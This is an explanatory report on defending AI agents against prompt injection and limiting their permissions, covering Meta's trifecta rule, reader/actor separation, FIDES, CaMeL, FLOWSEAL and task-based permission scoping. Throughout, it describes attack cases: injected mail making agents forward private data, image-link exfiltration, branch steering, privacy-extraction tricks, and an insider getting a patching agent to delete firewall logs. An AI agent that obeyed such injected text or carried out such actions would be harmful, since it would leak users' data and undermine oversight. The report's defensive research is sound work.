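Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical Email-Bot that summarises new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. If the bot has all three properties, a spam message could make it forward private emails to an attacker. Removing any one property would prevent this, but what the user loses depends on which one is removed.

| Properties kept | How the assistant works | What the attacker loses | What the user loses |
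|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | Processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | A way to get instructions to the model | Help with mail from strangers, including new customers |
| A and C | Has no sensitive data or systems, for example in a test environment | Anything worth stealing | Almost everything, since it cannot see the real inbox |
| A and B | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | A way to get the data out | Unattended replies to anyone new |

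For most offices, the most practical pair to allow is private data and untrusted content, because dealing with strangers' mail is much of the reason for having an inbox assistant. This works only if the deployer also blocks the less obvious ways for data to leave. For example, a summary that loads an image from an attacker's website could leak data without sending any email. The Frontier Model Forum describes software that stops an agent from automatically opening web addresses that are not already publicly indexed. An address built to carry stolen data would normally be new, so it would not be indexed.

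The B and C assistant has a different weakness because a trusted sender can pass on untrusted text. A friend may forward a stranger's message or lose control of an account. In another of Meta's examples, software filters all of an internal coding agent's data sources by author. This is safer than checking only who delivered the text, but it requires reliable records of authorship.

The A and C pair, untrusted input combined with the power to change things, is the most contentious. Meta expects an injection against such an agent to have "no meaningful impact". Willison objected in November 2025 that this combination can lead to harm even without private data. Meta's example is a research assistant that fills in web forms and sends many requests to arbitrary addresses. An attacker could use such an agent to post abuse, place false orders or flood another company's website. If the deployer counts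 a website that the agent can edit as a "sensitive system", the agent has all three properties and needs supervision.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which untrusted input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects once an agent has taken it in. This would rule out Meta's A and C pair unless every action open to the agent were harmless. The paper also says general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and recommends building narrower ones.

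Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns against treating it as a "finish line". A user may approve a malicious draft without reading it, and the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false statements in a reply.

An agent may change which two of the three capabilities it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal records. It must not regain web access afterwards, because an attacker's text from the earlier browsing could then cause it to send those records out. *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar check proposed by Google, based on an agent's recent history. A policy engine intercepts each tool request and could, for example, block external email if the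 agent has just processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves. That rule would miss an attacker's new website, because it would not yet be on any list of suspicious sources.

### Separating networks and data

The simplest way to remove a property is to cut a connection. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an agent's reach depends on its sandbox, the files it can access and its network egress policy, which sets the outside addresses it may contact. Some developers also offer a "logged out" mode that lets an agent act without the user's credentials. IMDA recommends self-contained environments with limited network and data access for high-risk tasks such as running code. It also suggests using MCP servers to filter out sensitive data.

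Such system-level limits are reliable but coarse. Suppose a company puts an invoice agent on a network segment where it can reach only the accounts database and the bank's payment service. An instruction hidden in an invoice could not make the agent send the ledger to an attacker's server, but it might still make the agent pay the attacker, because the bank is a permitted destination. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an assessment of one defence for business use, similarly notes that if a sandbox allows outgoing mail, an injected prompt can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. To prevent this, the system has to take account of where the data in each action came from.

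### Separate agents for reading and acting

One approach is to divide the job between two agents, so that the one that reads untrusted text has no dangerous tools. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, built such a pair for email. The reader agent opens messages and stores a summary, but has no tool for sending anything. The actor agent can send email, but sees only the summary. The reader writes the summary in JSON, a format with named fields, here for the sender, subject, summary and action items.

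Cheng and Tsao of TrendAI Lab took their attacks from a public contest that drew 461,640 submissions. After filtering and removing duplicates, they had 22,899 attacks, of which 649 worked against a single agent running GPT-5 mini. They then tried those 649 on three other designs.

| Design | Successful attacks out of 649 |
|---|---|
| One agent that writes its summary in JSON | 92 |
| Separate reader and actor, free-text summary | 2 |
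| Separate reader and actor, JSON summary | 0 |

Taking the sending tool away from the reader made far more difference than the format did. An agent can't use a tool it doesn't have, whatever the injected text says. Injected content still appeared in 63.7% of the summaries in the full design. A filter flagged suspicious summaries but let them all through so that the researchers could measure the leak. The actor therefore received traces of many attacks but did not act on them. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks written to survive summarising, and they give no figures for how well the two agents did their ordinary work.

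*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested both. A reader agent studies a bug report from an outside user and sends an actor agent a hint of at most 100 characters about what to do next. The actor can edit the code but never sees the report. The researchers hid attacks in reports of 232 real software faults. An ordinary agent running GPT-5.2 completed 61.2% of the tasks and obeyed the attacker in 97.0% of them. An actor that received nothing from the reader obeyed none of the attacks but completed no tasks. With the short hints, the pair completed 62.5% of the tasks and obeyed none of the attacks.

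The team then attacked the design with full knowledge of how it worked. They got the reader to copy a malicious hint word for word every time. A detector was supposed to block such hints, but in 57 of the 232 cases at least one got past it, and in 11 cases (4.7%) the actor carried out the attack. None of those 11 attacks worked again when repeated five times, so their success seems to have been partly luck. A company that processes thousands of outside reports would still be at risk, since an attacker can keep submitting them. Longer hints helped the actor complete more tasks but also gave attackers more room for malicious instructions. Running the two agents cost about twice as much as running one.

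### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control, a technique from conventional computer security, keeps a record of how far the system may trust each piece of data and who may see it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. The process has three steps:

1. When a tool returns data, software outside the model attaches labels. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.
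2. Anything derived from several pieces of data takes the strictest combination of their labels.
3. Before each tool call, software compares the labels with a fixed rule and either allows the call or blocks it.

For integrity, a single untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted. For confidentiality, only people who may read every source may read the result. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen may read one document, and Ben, Chen and Dita may read another. A summary of both has the label

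{Ana, Ben, Chen} ∩ {Ben, Chen, Dita} = {Ben, Chen}

and the software will refuse to email it to Dita, however persuasive the request. A second rule allows consequential actions, such as payments, only if no untrusted data influenced them.

Applied simply, these rules would soon stop an agent from working, because everything it did after reading one outside email would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable, a named container that the main model can pass to a tool without seeing its contents. The model can then, for example, have three emails forwarded to a colleague without reading them. If a task requires reading the text, a second model with no tools (a quarantined model) reads it and puts its answer in another variable.

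Some tasks require the main model to learn something from the text. If a user asks the agent to check three emails and add any meeting to the calendar, the main model has to know whether there is a meeting request. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer only yes or no. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer and a false calendar entry, but could not order the agent to do something else, because a yes or no cannot contain an instruction.

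Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with hidden attacks. Against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. With the rules switched on, no attack broke them. The table shows the share of tasks each design completed when not under attack.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
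| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's poor handling of variables. Using the more capable o1 model raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. But many of the banking failures were intentional, because those tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment, which the rules are designed to prevent. Labels cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one that arrives by the same route.

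Several of the same Microsoft researchers later argued that such comparisons are unfair to the secure designs, because companies rarely let an undefended agent make payments unattended and its high score doesn't reflect the approvals it would need in practice. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counted only the tasks that an agent could finish without asking anyone. Using the o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks this way, FIDES finished 50.1%, and the paper's own system, PRUDENTIA, finished 59.1%. PRUDENTIA did better largely because it tells the model the rules so that the model can plan around them.

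PRUDENTIA can also prompt a person to vouch for a piece of data. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. This saves time, but a careless check can do more harm. If the email also contained a hidden eleventh job and the person missed it, the system would treat that job as trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their security results that reviewers would catch malicious actions.

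Labels can also protect against people who ask for private information. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that knows a man's medical diagnosis. His former wife sends it a shared document with a blank section for its professional notes, and it fills in the diagnosis. The assistant has strict instructions to seek consent whenever someone requests information, but it doesn't recognise the document as a request. Even with those instructions in place, this trick and two similar ones extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the private items.

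The team's defence, FLOWSEAL, labels records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share, whether or not the model detects a privacy problem. Leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3%, and the agent still completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best rival defence. Shim and colleagues did not test FLOWSEAL against prompt injection, so it is not a complete defence for deployers. It also relies on a separate model to judge whether text reveals a protected record.

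### CaMeL and plans written in advance

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, goes further and fixes the agent's plan before any untrusted text arrives. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request, but no outside data, and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
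3. If the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as code examines the values and allows or denies the call.

An injected instruction can therefore change a value but cannot add a step. The policies in step 5 are meant to stop a corrupted value from doing harm. Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate this with a short plan and a rule. A user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a team channel and tell him about a meeting. Suppose an attacker has posted a false address for him there.

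| Step in the plan | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Read the channel's messages | The messages, including the attacker's | Untrusted |
| Have the quarantined model find Bob's address | The attacker's address | Output of the quarantined model, which ranks below untrusted |
| Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address | None, because the policy blocks the call | The recipient must be trusted |

The trick has worked on the quarantined model, but the message is not sent. The policy blocks it because of where the address came from, whether or not the address looks suspicious, so it would also block the message if the address were really Bob's. A better plan would take the address from a staff directory that the company has labelled as trusted.

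CaMeL would discover this problem only on reaching the last step, perhaps after a long task. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before anything runs. It converts the plan into a map of every path that the program could take, and tests rules such as

AG(send message → recipient trusted)

where A means "on all paths" and G means "at every step". If the rule fails, the privileged model receives an example of a path that breaks it and can rewrite the plan. The check errs on the side of caution with loops and so rejects some safe plans. CaMeL's choice of language also makes such proofs harder, since Python lets a program decide many things only as it runs, a weakness that *Operationalizing CaMeL* had pointed out.

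CaMeL's security greatly reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. In AgentDojo tests by Hu and colleagues with the Gemini 2.5 Flash model, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 30.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for an undefended agent. They allowed it three attempts at a plan instead of the usual ten, but put its score with ten at only about 35%. Their own short-hint design completed 62.9% of tasks, with an attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieved their goal) of 0.1%. However, it offers no formal guarantee, and the attacks in these tests did not adapt to it. Deployers must therefore choose between CaMeL's stronger assurance and a system that completes more tasks but that a better attack may defeat.

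Plans made in advance suit work with predictable steps, such as sending the same report every week, but they work poorly for debugging, where each discovery determines the next step. Computer-use agents are also hard to plan for. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write branches for everything that might appear on screen. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

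It also had a weakness that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. A plan may sensibly include a branch that closes any cookie notice. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the agent clicks it and lands on a malicious website while still following its plan exactly. CaMeL's policies help little here, because the same click action could close a notice or delete a file.

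### Separation in deployed systems

Companies have begun to use simpler forms of separation. IMDA's framework describes three examples, though it reports no attack tests for any of them.

The strictest separation comes from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells privacy technology and runs its own monthly payroll with an agent. Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that other software cannot read, and all calculations on them happen there. The agent receives only meaningless reference numbers for employees and general reasons for any problem, such as the category of a rejected expense claim. An attacker who took complete control of the model would therefore find no salaries in its context.

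IMDA describes the risk of such a leak as "eliminated by design", which is fair as far as the agent's context is concerned. But the agent still helps validate expense claims and trigger a bank transfer. Under Meta's definitions, payroll is a sensitive system even if the agent never sees a salary, so an agent that reads employees' claims and triggers payments arguably has all three properties. The remaining protection comes from limits that the human resources director sets before each run, including caps on expense claims and a ceiling on the total transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. The hardware blocks anything outside these limits, but a false claim within the caps and the margin could still go through.

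Stability Solutions' public-facing agent, Howard, answers outsiders' questions through Slack or a website and has its own memory. An outsider who tricks Howard should reach only the data that the internal agents have selected for it, whereas the same trick on an internal agent could expose the whole company. But if Howard's conversations went back into the internal agents' memory, outsiders' text would reach agents that can change systems. IMDA does not say whether Stability prevents this.

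By default, MSD confines vendors' agents to their own products. This rule would stop a sales platform's agent, which reads customers' messages, from opening research files held elsewhere, but it does not separate functions within a single platform. An office suite, for example, may contain all three parts of the trifecta: confidential documents, emails from strangers and the ability to send email. The rule therefore limits how far an attack can spread, but a deployer would still need to restrict what the agent can do inside the suite.

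### Leaks that remain

Shared memory can undo a separation between sessions. Suppose an agent browses the web on Monday without access to private data, and saves as fact something an attacker planted on a page. On Thursday it works in the inbox and reads its memory, with no web access but with permission to email anyone. The agent seemed to have only two of Meta's properties on each day, but the attacker's text has now reached an agent that can read private mail and send it out. Memory should carry the same labels as any other data, so that Thursday's session counts as having untrusted input. IMDA recommends limiting the memory that agents share, and warns that shared context can pass sensitive data to less secure agents.

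Summaries are a similar leak. IMDA advises that agents communicate through structured messages, such as typed function calls, instead of free text. This helps only if the fields are too narrow to carry an attacker's text, such as a date or a choice from a fixed list. The reader and actor tests showed that a JSON message with a free-text summary field can carry an attacker's whole paragraph. Even a well-guarded summary may be false. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary, which the agent would then send.

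All the label-based systems also assume that the labels are correct. For their tests, Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if the benchmark's attacks were known to use it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. It might label its supplier database as trusted because staff maintain it, and forget that suppliers type in their own addresses and notes. If it labels too much as untrusted, the agent will keep stopping, and staff will be tempted to relax the labels. The designs also assume that the tools are trustworthy, so their guarantees don't cover a malicious MCP server with a misleading description.

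Blocking every forbidden message doesn't stop all leaks, because an agent's choices can reveal what it knows. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an observer could learn something from the order in which FIDES calls its tools. Shim and colleagues turned this kind of leak into an attack. They gave an assistant a page that mixed true and invented private records and asked it to tidy up. The records it kept were the true ones. In a trial with live Gmail and Notion accounts, the attack exposed 34.7% of the private items, even with a model checking for privacy violations. FLOWSEAL reduced the figure to zero by checking edits to shared pages as well as outgoing messages. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that an action can be dangerous because of what influenced it as well as what it contains.

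Separation offers limited protection against mistakes an agent makes without an attacker's involvement. In one AgentDojo test, a user asked FIDES to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES saw a large payment, judged it suspicious without opening the description and changed the password. This broke no rule because FIDES had used only trusted data. In an everyday example from Google's paper on agent security, which Willison quotes, a user asks an agent to email Mike about a project and the agent picks the wrong Mike. A confidentiality label would stop the message only if that Mike wasn't allowed to read it.

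## Agent identities and permissions

When an agent emails the wrong person, the mail system sends the message because the agent presented a valid credential, meaning a password, key or token that gives a program access. Authentication establishes who is presenting the credential, and authorisation determines what they may do with it. Companies have long managed both for employees, whose duties change slowly. An agent's task may change within minutes, for example from reading a contract to paying a supplier. If the agent has permissions for both tasks the whole time, it has more access than either task requires.

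### Giving each agent its own identity

IMDA recommends that every agent have a unique identity that it can prove cryptographically. Typically, the agent's software signs its requests with a private key, and the service checks the signature against a matching public key. An impostor who knows only the agent's name cannot produce the signature. IMDA also advises tying the identity to a supervising agent, a user or a department, so that someone is accountable for the agent. Logs should show in what capacity the agent acted, since the same agent might maintain a database on its own and also answer questions for a manager. A central system should issue all identities and track their permissions, so that the organisation can remove those it no longer needs.

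The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise keeping a registry of approved agents and their roles, refusing access to any agent or key missing from it, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running. They also warn against keys that never change or that several agents share. Someone who steals a shared key can pose as any of the agents that use it, and cancelling the key stops all of them.

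An agent's prompt and tools can change while its name stays the same. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the agent's definition, when the organisation registers the agent. Software recomputes the hash before each task and does not start the agent if it differs from the stored one. Any deliberate change to the definition therefore requires a new registration. However, the hash covers only what the deployer can see, so a vendor could update a hosted model without changing the hash.

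A proven identity doesn't make a request legitimate. In the agencies' hypothetical procurement fraud, every false payment comes from an agent with a genuine identity.

### Acting on a user's behalf

Most office agents work for somebody, and a service needs to know both who that is and which agent is asking. If the agent simply logs in as the user, the service can't tell them apart. *On-behalf-of* tokens solve this within OAuth, the standard that lets people give one application limited access to their account in another. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the exchange:

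1. The agent sends the authorisation server its own credential and the user's token.
2. The server issues a new token that names the user in one field and the agent in another.
3. The service that receives the token reads both names before it decides what to allow.

IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, in which the agent acts for the user without constraints, from delegation with a limited scope and conditions. With a limited scope, the agent's access is the overlap of three sets:

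access = user's rights ∩ agent's role ∩ what the task needs

Suppose a finance manager can read salaries and approve payments of up to $50,000. Her invoice agent can read any invoice and approve up to $1,000. If she asks the agent to check one invoice, the overlap between her permissions, the agent's permissions and what the task requires is permission to read that invoice.

An agent that works overnight may need permission when its user is away from the computer. *AI Identity* describes a method in which the agent asks the identity provider directly, the provider sends a prompt to the user's phone, and the agent gets a token only after the user approves. This safeguard depends on how accurately the prompt describes what the agent will do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes a research system called SUDP in which the user approves a standardised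 description of one operation, and a separate program that holds the password carries out exactly that operation. The agent never sees the password, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't use the approval for anything else.

Ordinary tokens are much less precise. Zhou and Zhang note that the current MCP and Agent2Agent standards provide only coarse permissions. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), OAuth and its extensions determine whether a program may act for a user on a given resource when the server issues the token. They do not account for what the agent does afterwards or which permitted operations it combines.

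### Short-lived credentials and a check at every call

The agencies say credentials should expire when the job is complete, and agents should obtain credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use. They also recommend that a central service verify identity and authorisation for every request. Many systems check permissions only at start-up, so a contractor's agent may keep reading files after the contract ends.

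Token expiry and repeated checks protect against different failures. A token that lasts ten minutes is useless to someone who steals it a day later, but an injection in the second minute can still use it. The check at each call has to catch that misuse, so it must examine more than the tool's name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which to apply least privilege, illustrated here with an agent that refunds a customer's order.

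| Level | What the software limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | The tools the agent can see | It has a refund tool but no payroll tool |
| Invocation | Whether this step needs the tool | It can refund only after it has found the order |
| Argument | The object, recipient or amount | It can refund this order to the original card, up to the price paid |
| Data | How much of the result reaches the model | It sees the last four digits of the card |
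| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | A sub-agent can look up orders but not refund them |

Permission can also lapse between a decision and its effect. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review it and emails it to a client. While the message is queued, the client's contact may change or a manager may withdraw approval. If the mail server fails to confirm delivery, the assistant may send the report twice. A check when the assistant first calls the email tool would miss these problems, so the system has to check again when it sends the message.

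In the same example, the minimum access the agent needs depends on how it decides to do the job. It could process the records on the company's own machines or send them to an outside service, which would also require permission to disclose them. Both plans produce the report, so a deployer that checks only the report would not notice the difference.

A central check creates a new dependency. Kaptein and colleagues point out that if the check fails, the organisation must either stop its agents or let them run unchecked. They recommend stopping the agents wherever regulation requires the controls.

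### Who is asking, and for what

Checking only an agent's permissions can let people use the agent to do things they aren't authorised to do themselves. In the agencies' example, a patching agent installed a patch and deleted the firewall logs at the request of an insider outside the privileged IT group. The agent was allowed to change those files, but the system didn't check whether the insider was.

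An on-behalf-of token would have given the log server the employee's name, and the server could have refused the request. That would not help if the insider worked in IT and was entitled to delete logs. In that case, permission has to depend on the purpose of the access. Installing a patch requires changing program files, not deleting logs, so a permission for patching should exclude the logs, whoever makes the request.

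Somebody still has to define the task. The insider's message mentions two jobs, and software that infers permissions from its wording could treat deleting logs as one of them. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that can inform a decision and the authority to grant access. A staff directory may help an agent find the right recipient, but it cannot approve sending that person a file. Similarly, the insider's message is good evidence of what the insider wants, but not of what the company allows. A fixed task type, such as "install this patch on these machines", would be harder to expand to include deleting logs.

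The agencies also recommend a backstop that doesn't depend on interpreting the request: running agents in environments where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

### Noyan's three-part gate

Writing a permission list for every task by hand would take too long. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposed automating the job and released a set of test tasks. The independent researcher then measured how well the design worked in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). An agent receives a permission only if it passes three filters:

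- **Role ceiling:** a fixed list of everything the user's department may ever need.
- **Task classifier:** a model, separate from the agent, that reads the task and predicts which permissions it requires.
- **Forbidden combinations:** fixed rules that remove one permission when it appears together with another, such as web requests alongside access to the database.

The tests used a fictional software company, TechCorp, with six departments. A language model read TechCorp's written policy and invented 600 requests from employees. In a separate step, a model labelled each request with only the permissions it needed, from a list of 15 that included reading the company wiki, querying the database and emailing outsiders. Experts checked the labels on 60 of the requests and agreed closely with them. Noyan trained the classifier, a small model called RoBERTa-large, on 500 requests and tested it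 on the other 100.

To measure exposure, Noyan gave each permission a weight according to its risk. Four permissions have a weight of 3, eight have a weight of 2 and three have a weight of 1, so an agent with all of them has an exposure of

(4 × 3) + (8 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 31

A finance department might ask an agent to find the customers whose payments are overdue and email them a reminder. The agent would need to read the database (weight 3) and email people outside the organisation (weight 3).

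| Permissions granted | Exposure left | Exposure removed | Can the agent do the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 31 | 0% | Yes |
| Finance's role ceiling | 19 | 39% | Yes |
| Database, external email and uploaded files | 7 | 77% | Yes |
| Database and external email | 6 | 81% | Yes |
| Database only | 3 | 90% | No |

The last row has the best score, although the agent can't send the reminders. The measure counts every permission removed, including those the task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The score is of little use without the share of tasks that lost a necessary permission.

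| Filters in use | Average exposure left | Exposure removed | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 4.89 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

Limiting permissions by task removes far more access than limiting them by role. Each department does varied work, so a permission ceiling broad enough for all of it leaves most requests with much more access than they need. Adding the ceiling to the classifier gained only 0.2 percentage points, and this gain was spurious because it came from two tasks in which the ceiling removed a permission the task required.

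The classifier's score is also close to the maximum a useful system could reach, since only 0.53 of the 4.89 points it left in place were unnecessary. The tasks need some access, so even a classifier that made no mistakes would have scored about 85% at most. The larger problem is the 21% of tasks that it would have stopped or sent back for another permission. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that, for use in a real company, fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission and precision (roughly the share of granted permissions that are correct) should be at least 0.90.

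No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model that Noyan tried as the classifier, withheld needed permissions less often. At its most permissive setting, it failed 10% of tasks, but its precision fell to 0.70. Routing external email through a fixed list of approved cases raised RoBERTa's precision to 0.94 and cut its failure rate from 21% to 18%, still almost twice the limit.

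The rules against forbidden combinations had no effect when applied after the RoBERTa classifier, which was strict enough not to grant a banned pair. Noyan then removed the classifier to test the rules as a fallback. The rules cut the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics. In 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, the agent didn't need both permissions in the banned pair, but the rules had removed one because the department's ceiling contained the other.

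### What one synthetic company can show

Noyan's experiment shows that a small, cheap model can predict most of the access an office request needs from its text. Companies settled for setting permissions by role because nobody had time to set them for every task an employee did. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can set permissions for each task in less than a second.

The percentages are much less likely to apply elsewhere. Models wrote both the requests and the labels from the same policy document, so the tasks may fit TechCorp's departments more neatly than real work would. The classifier was tested only on the six departments it was trained on, so its performance on a seventh is unknown. With only 100 test tasks, a measured failure rate of 21% is compatible with a true rate of about 14% to 30%.

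No agent carried out any of the tasks, and none of the requests came from an attacker. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much if someone tampered with the task description, and calls trust in it the strongest assumption in the design. The patching request is an example, since it openly asks for the dangerous action. The role ceiling and the forbidden combinations would still apply, but the ceiling removes only 28% of exposure, so it would offer weak protection if the classifier failed.

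Some mistakes also come from how the permissions are defined. A single database permission covers both harmless product tables and customers' personal details, and accounted for 34% of the unnecessary exposure. Noyan suggests splitting it by how sensitive the data is, which would probably help more than a better classifier.

A deployer could measure the error rate on its own work before relying on such a system. Noyan's design has an observe-only mode in which the agent keeps all the permissions its role allows, while software records each use of a tool that the classifier would have withheld. Staff could then separate the harmless tasks that the classifier would have broken from the actions it would have been right to stop. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also calls for measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, and notes that the field has no agreed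 criteria for judging these systems.

### Permissions that are dangerous in sequence

Noyan's fallback rules blocked so many legitimate tasks because they were based on what an agent could do, before it had done anything. Noyan suggests letting the agent keep both permissions and blocking the second only after it has used the first, but has not tested this. This approach would require software that keeps track of the agent's earlier steps.

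Kaptein and colleagues give a general form for such rules. Each policy is a function

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

where A is the agent and its registered details, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s\* is the step it proposes next, and Σ is a record shared across all the organisation's agents. The result is meant to be the probability that the next step would break the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns 0 for allowed or 1 for forbidden. An instruction in a prompt is not a case at all, since it may make a bad step less likely but cannot stop one.

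Their policy against data theft can be written as

π = σ_max ÷ σ_ceiling, if s\* sends data outside the organisation
π = 0, otherwise

Here σ_max is the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read during the task, and σ_ceiling is the top of the scale. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 4 and a sales agent takes four steps.

| Proposed step | Most sensitive data read so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
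| Read the public price list (sensitivity 0) | None | 0 |
| Email the price list to a customer | 0 | 0 ÷ 4 = 0 |
| Read another client's contract (sensitivity 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Email the price list to a second customer | 3 | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |

The two emails use the same permission and contain the same file, but only the second gets a high score, because by then the agent could include something from the contract. The organisation sets the score thresholds that determine whether software allows a step, pauses it for review or blocks it. The second email was harmless, so pausing it would waste someone's time. Labels that follow each piece of data, as in FIDES, could distinguish the price list from the contract. The path policy is less precise but requires storing only one number for each task.

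Compliance with some rules depends on what several agents do. For example, a bank may have to keep its advisers, who know about unannounced deals, separate from its traders. If an advisory agent reads a deal file and then asks a trading agent for help, each may stay within its own permissions while the exchange breaches that separation. The software can check the shared record Σ to find out whether one side has already opened restricted data.

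Such policies need careful wording. Another example from Kaptein and colleagues blocks an external action by a high-risk agent unless a human approval appears somewhere in the path. Read literally, this rule would let approval of the first email also cover the twentieth. Tying each approval to one operation, as SUDP does, would be safer.

Combining the scores is also awkward. Kaptein and colleagues calculate the chance that a step breaks at least one policy as

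v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, which could block a step that no single policy would have blocked. The formula treats the policies as independent, although several may depend on the same fact. The scores are also not yet true probabilities, because nobody has enough records of real violations to calibrate them.

A rule that depends on past actions can fail when requests arrive together. If two agents share a $1,000 budget and each asks for $600 at the same moment, software that checks both requests before recording either will approve $1,200. Zhou and Zhang note that the guarantee of *Bounded Agents*, which also tracks history and budgets, holds only if the software decides on requests one at a time. Another problem is that an agent that can run code may write a script that reads a file and sends it away,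 which the policy software treats as a single step.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* contains no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, a Dutch company developing a product of this kind. Their argument that some violations exist only in the sequence of actions is still sound, because neither reading the contract nor sending an email is wrong by itself. No one has measured how often path policies would catch real violations or interrupt legitimate work.

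### Least autonomy

A path policy checks steps as they happen, whereas *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes how to look for dangerous combinations before any agent runs. Least privilege limits what each agent can access, while Parisel's "least autonomy" also counts what the agent might achieve through other agents. An agent's *effective autonomy* consists of its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through a chain of agents. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, such as a request queue, or if the two can exchange messages.

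Parisel measures how far apart two resources are in the company's structure:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and rises with the resources' sensitivity. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which has a depth of 1. If each has a sensitive resource and F is 1.75, the distance between the two resources is 1.75 × 2⁻³, or about 0.22. Two equally sensitive resources in the same finance team, at a depth of 3, are 0.014 apart. The model counts an influence link between two agents only if the largest distance between their relevant permissions reaches a threshold, which is 0.22 in this example.

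A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- The resources within each agent's effective autonomy are no further apart than a set limit, here 0.5.
- The organisation has expressly authorised every influence link.
- No agents can combine to get around an approval or to connect areas that policy keeps apart.

The third condition tests for what Parisel calls collusion, which need not be intentional. In one case, an agent requests the release of a restricted item and a second agent decides whether to grant it. The first agent also writes the evidence that the second reads, so it can influence the decision on its own request. Both agents stay within the distance limit and would probably pass a review of their individual permissions, but the collusion test flags the pair.

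The test catches this case partly by chance. The link between the agents reaches the threshold only because the decider can also read an unrelated deployment policy in Engineering. Without that permission, the widest distance would fall to 1.75 × 2⁻⁵, or 0.055, and the model would no longer record the link, even though the requester could still write its own evidence. A lower threshold would catch the case, but someone would have more links to review.

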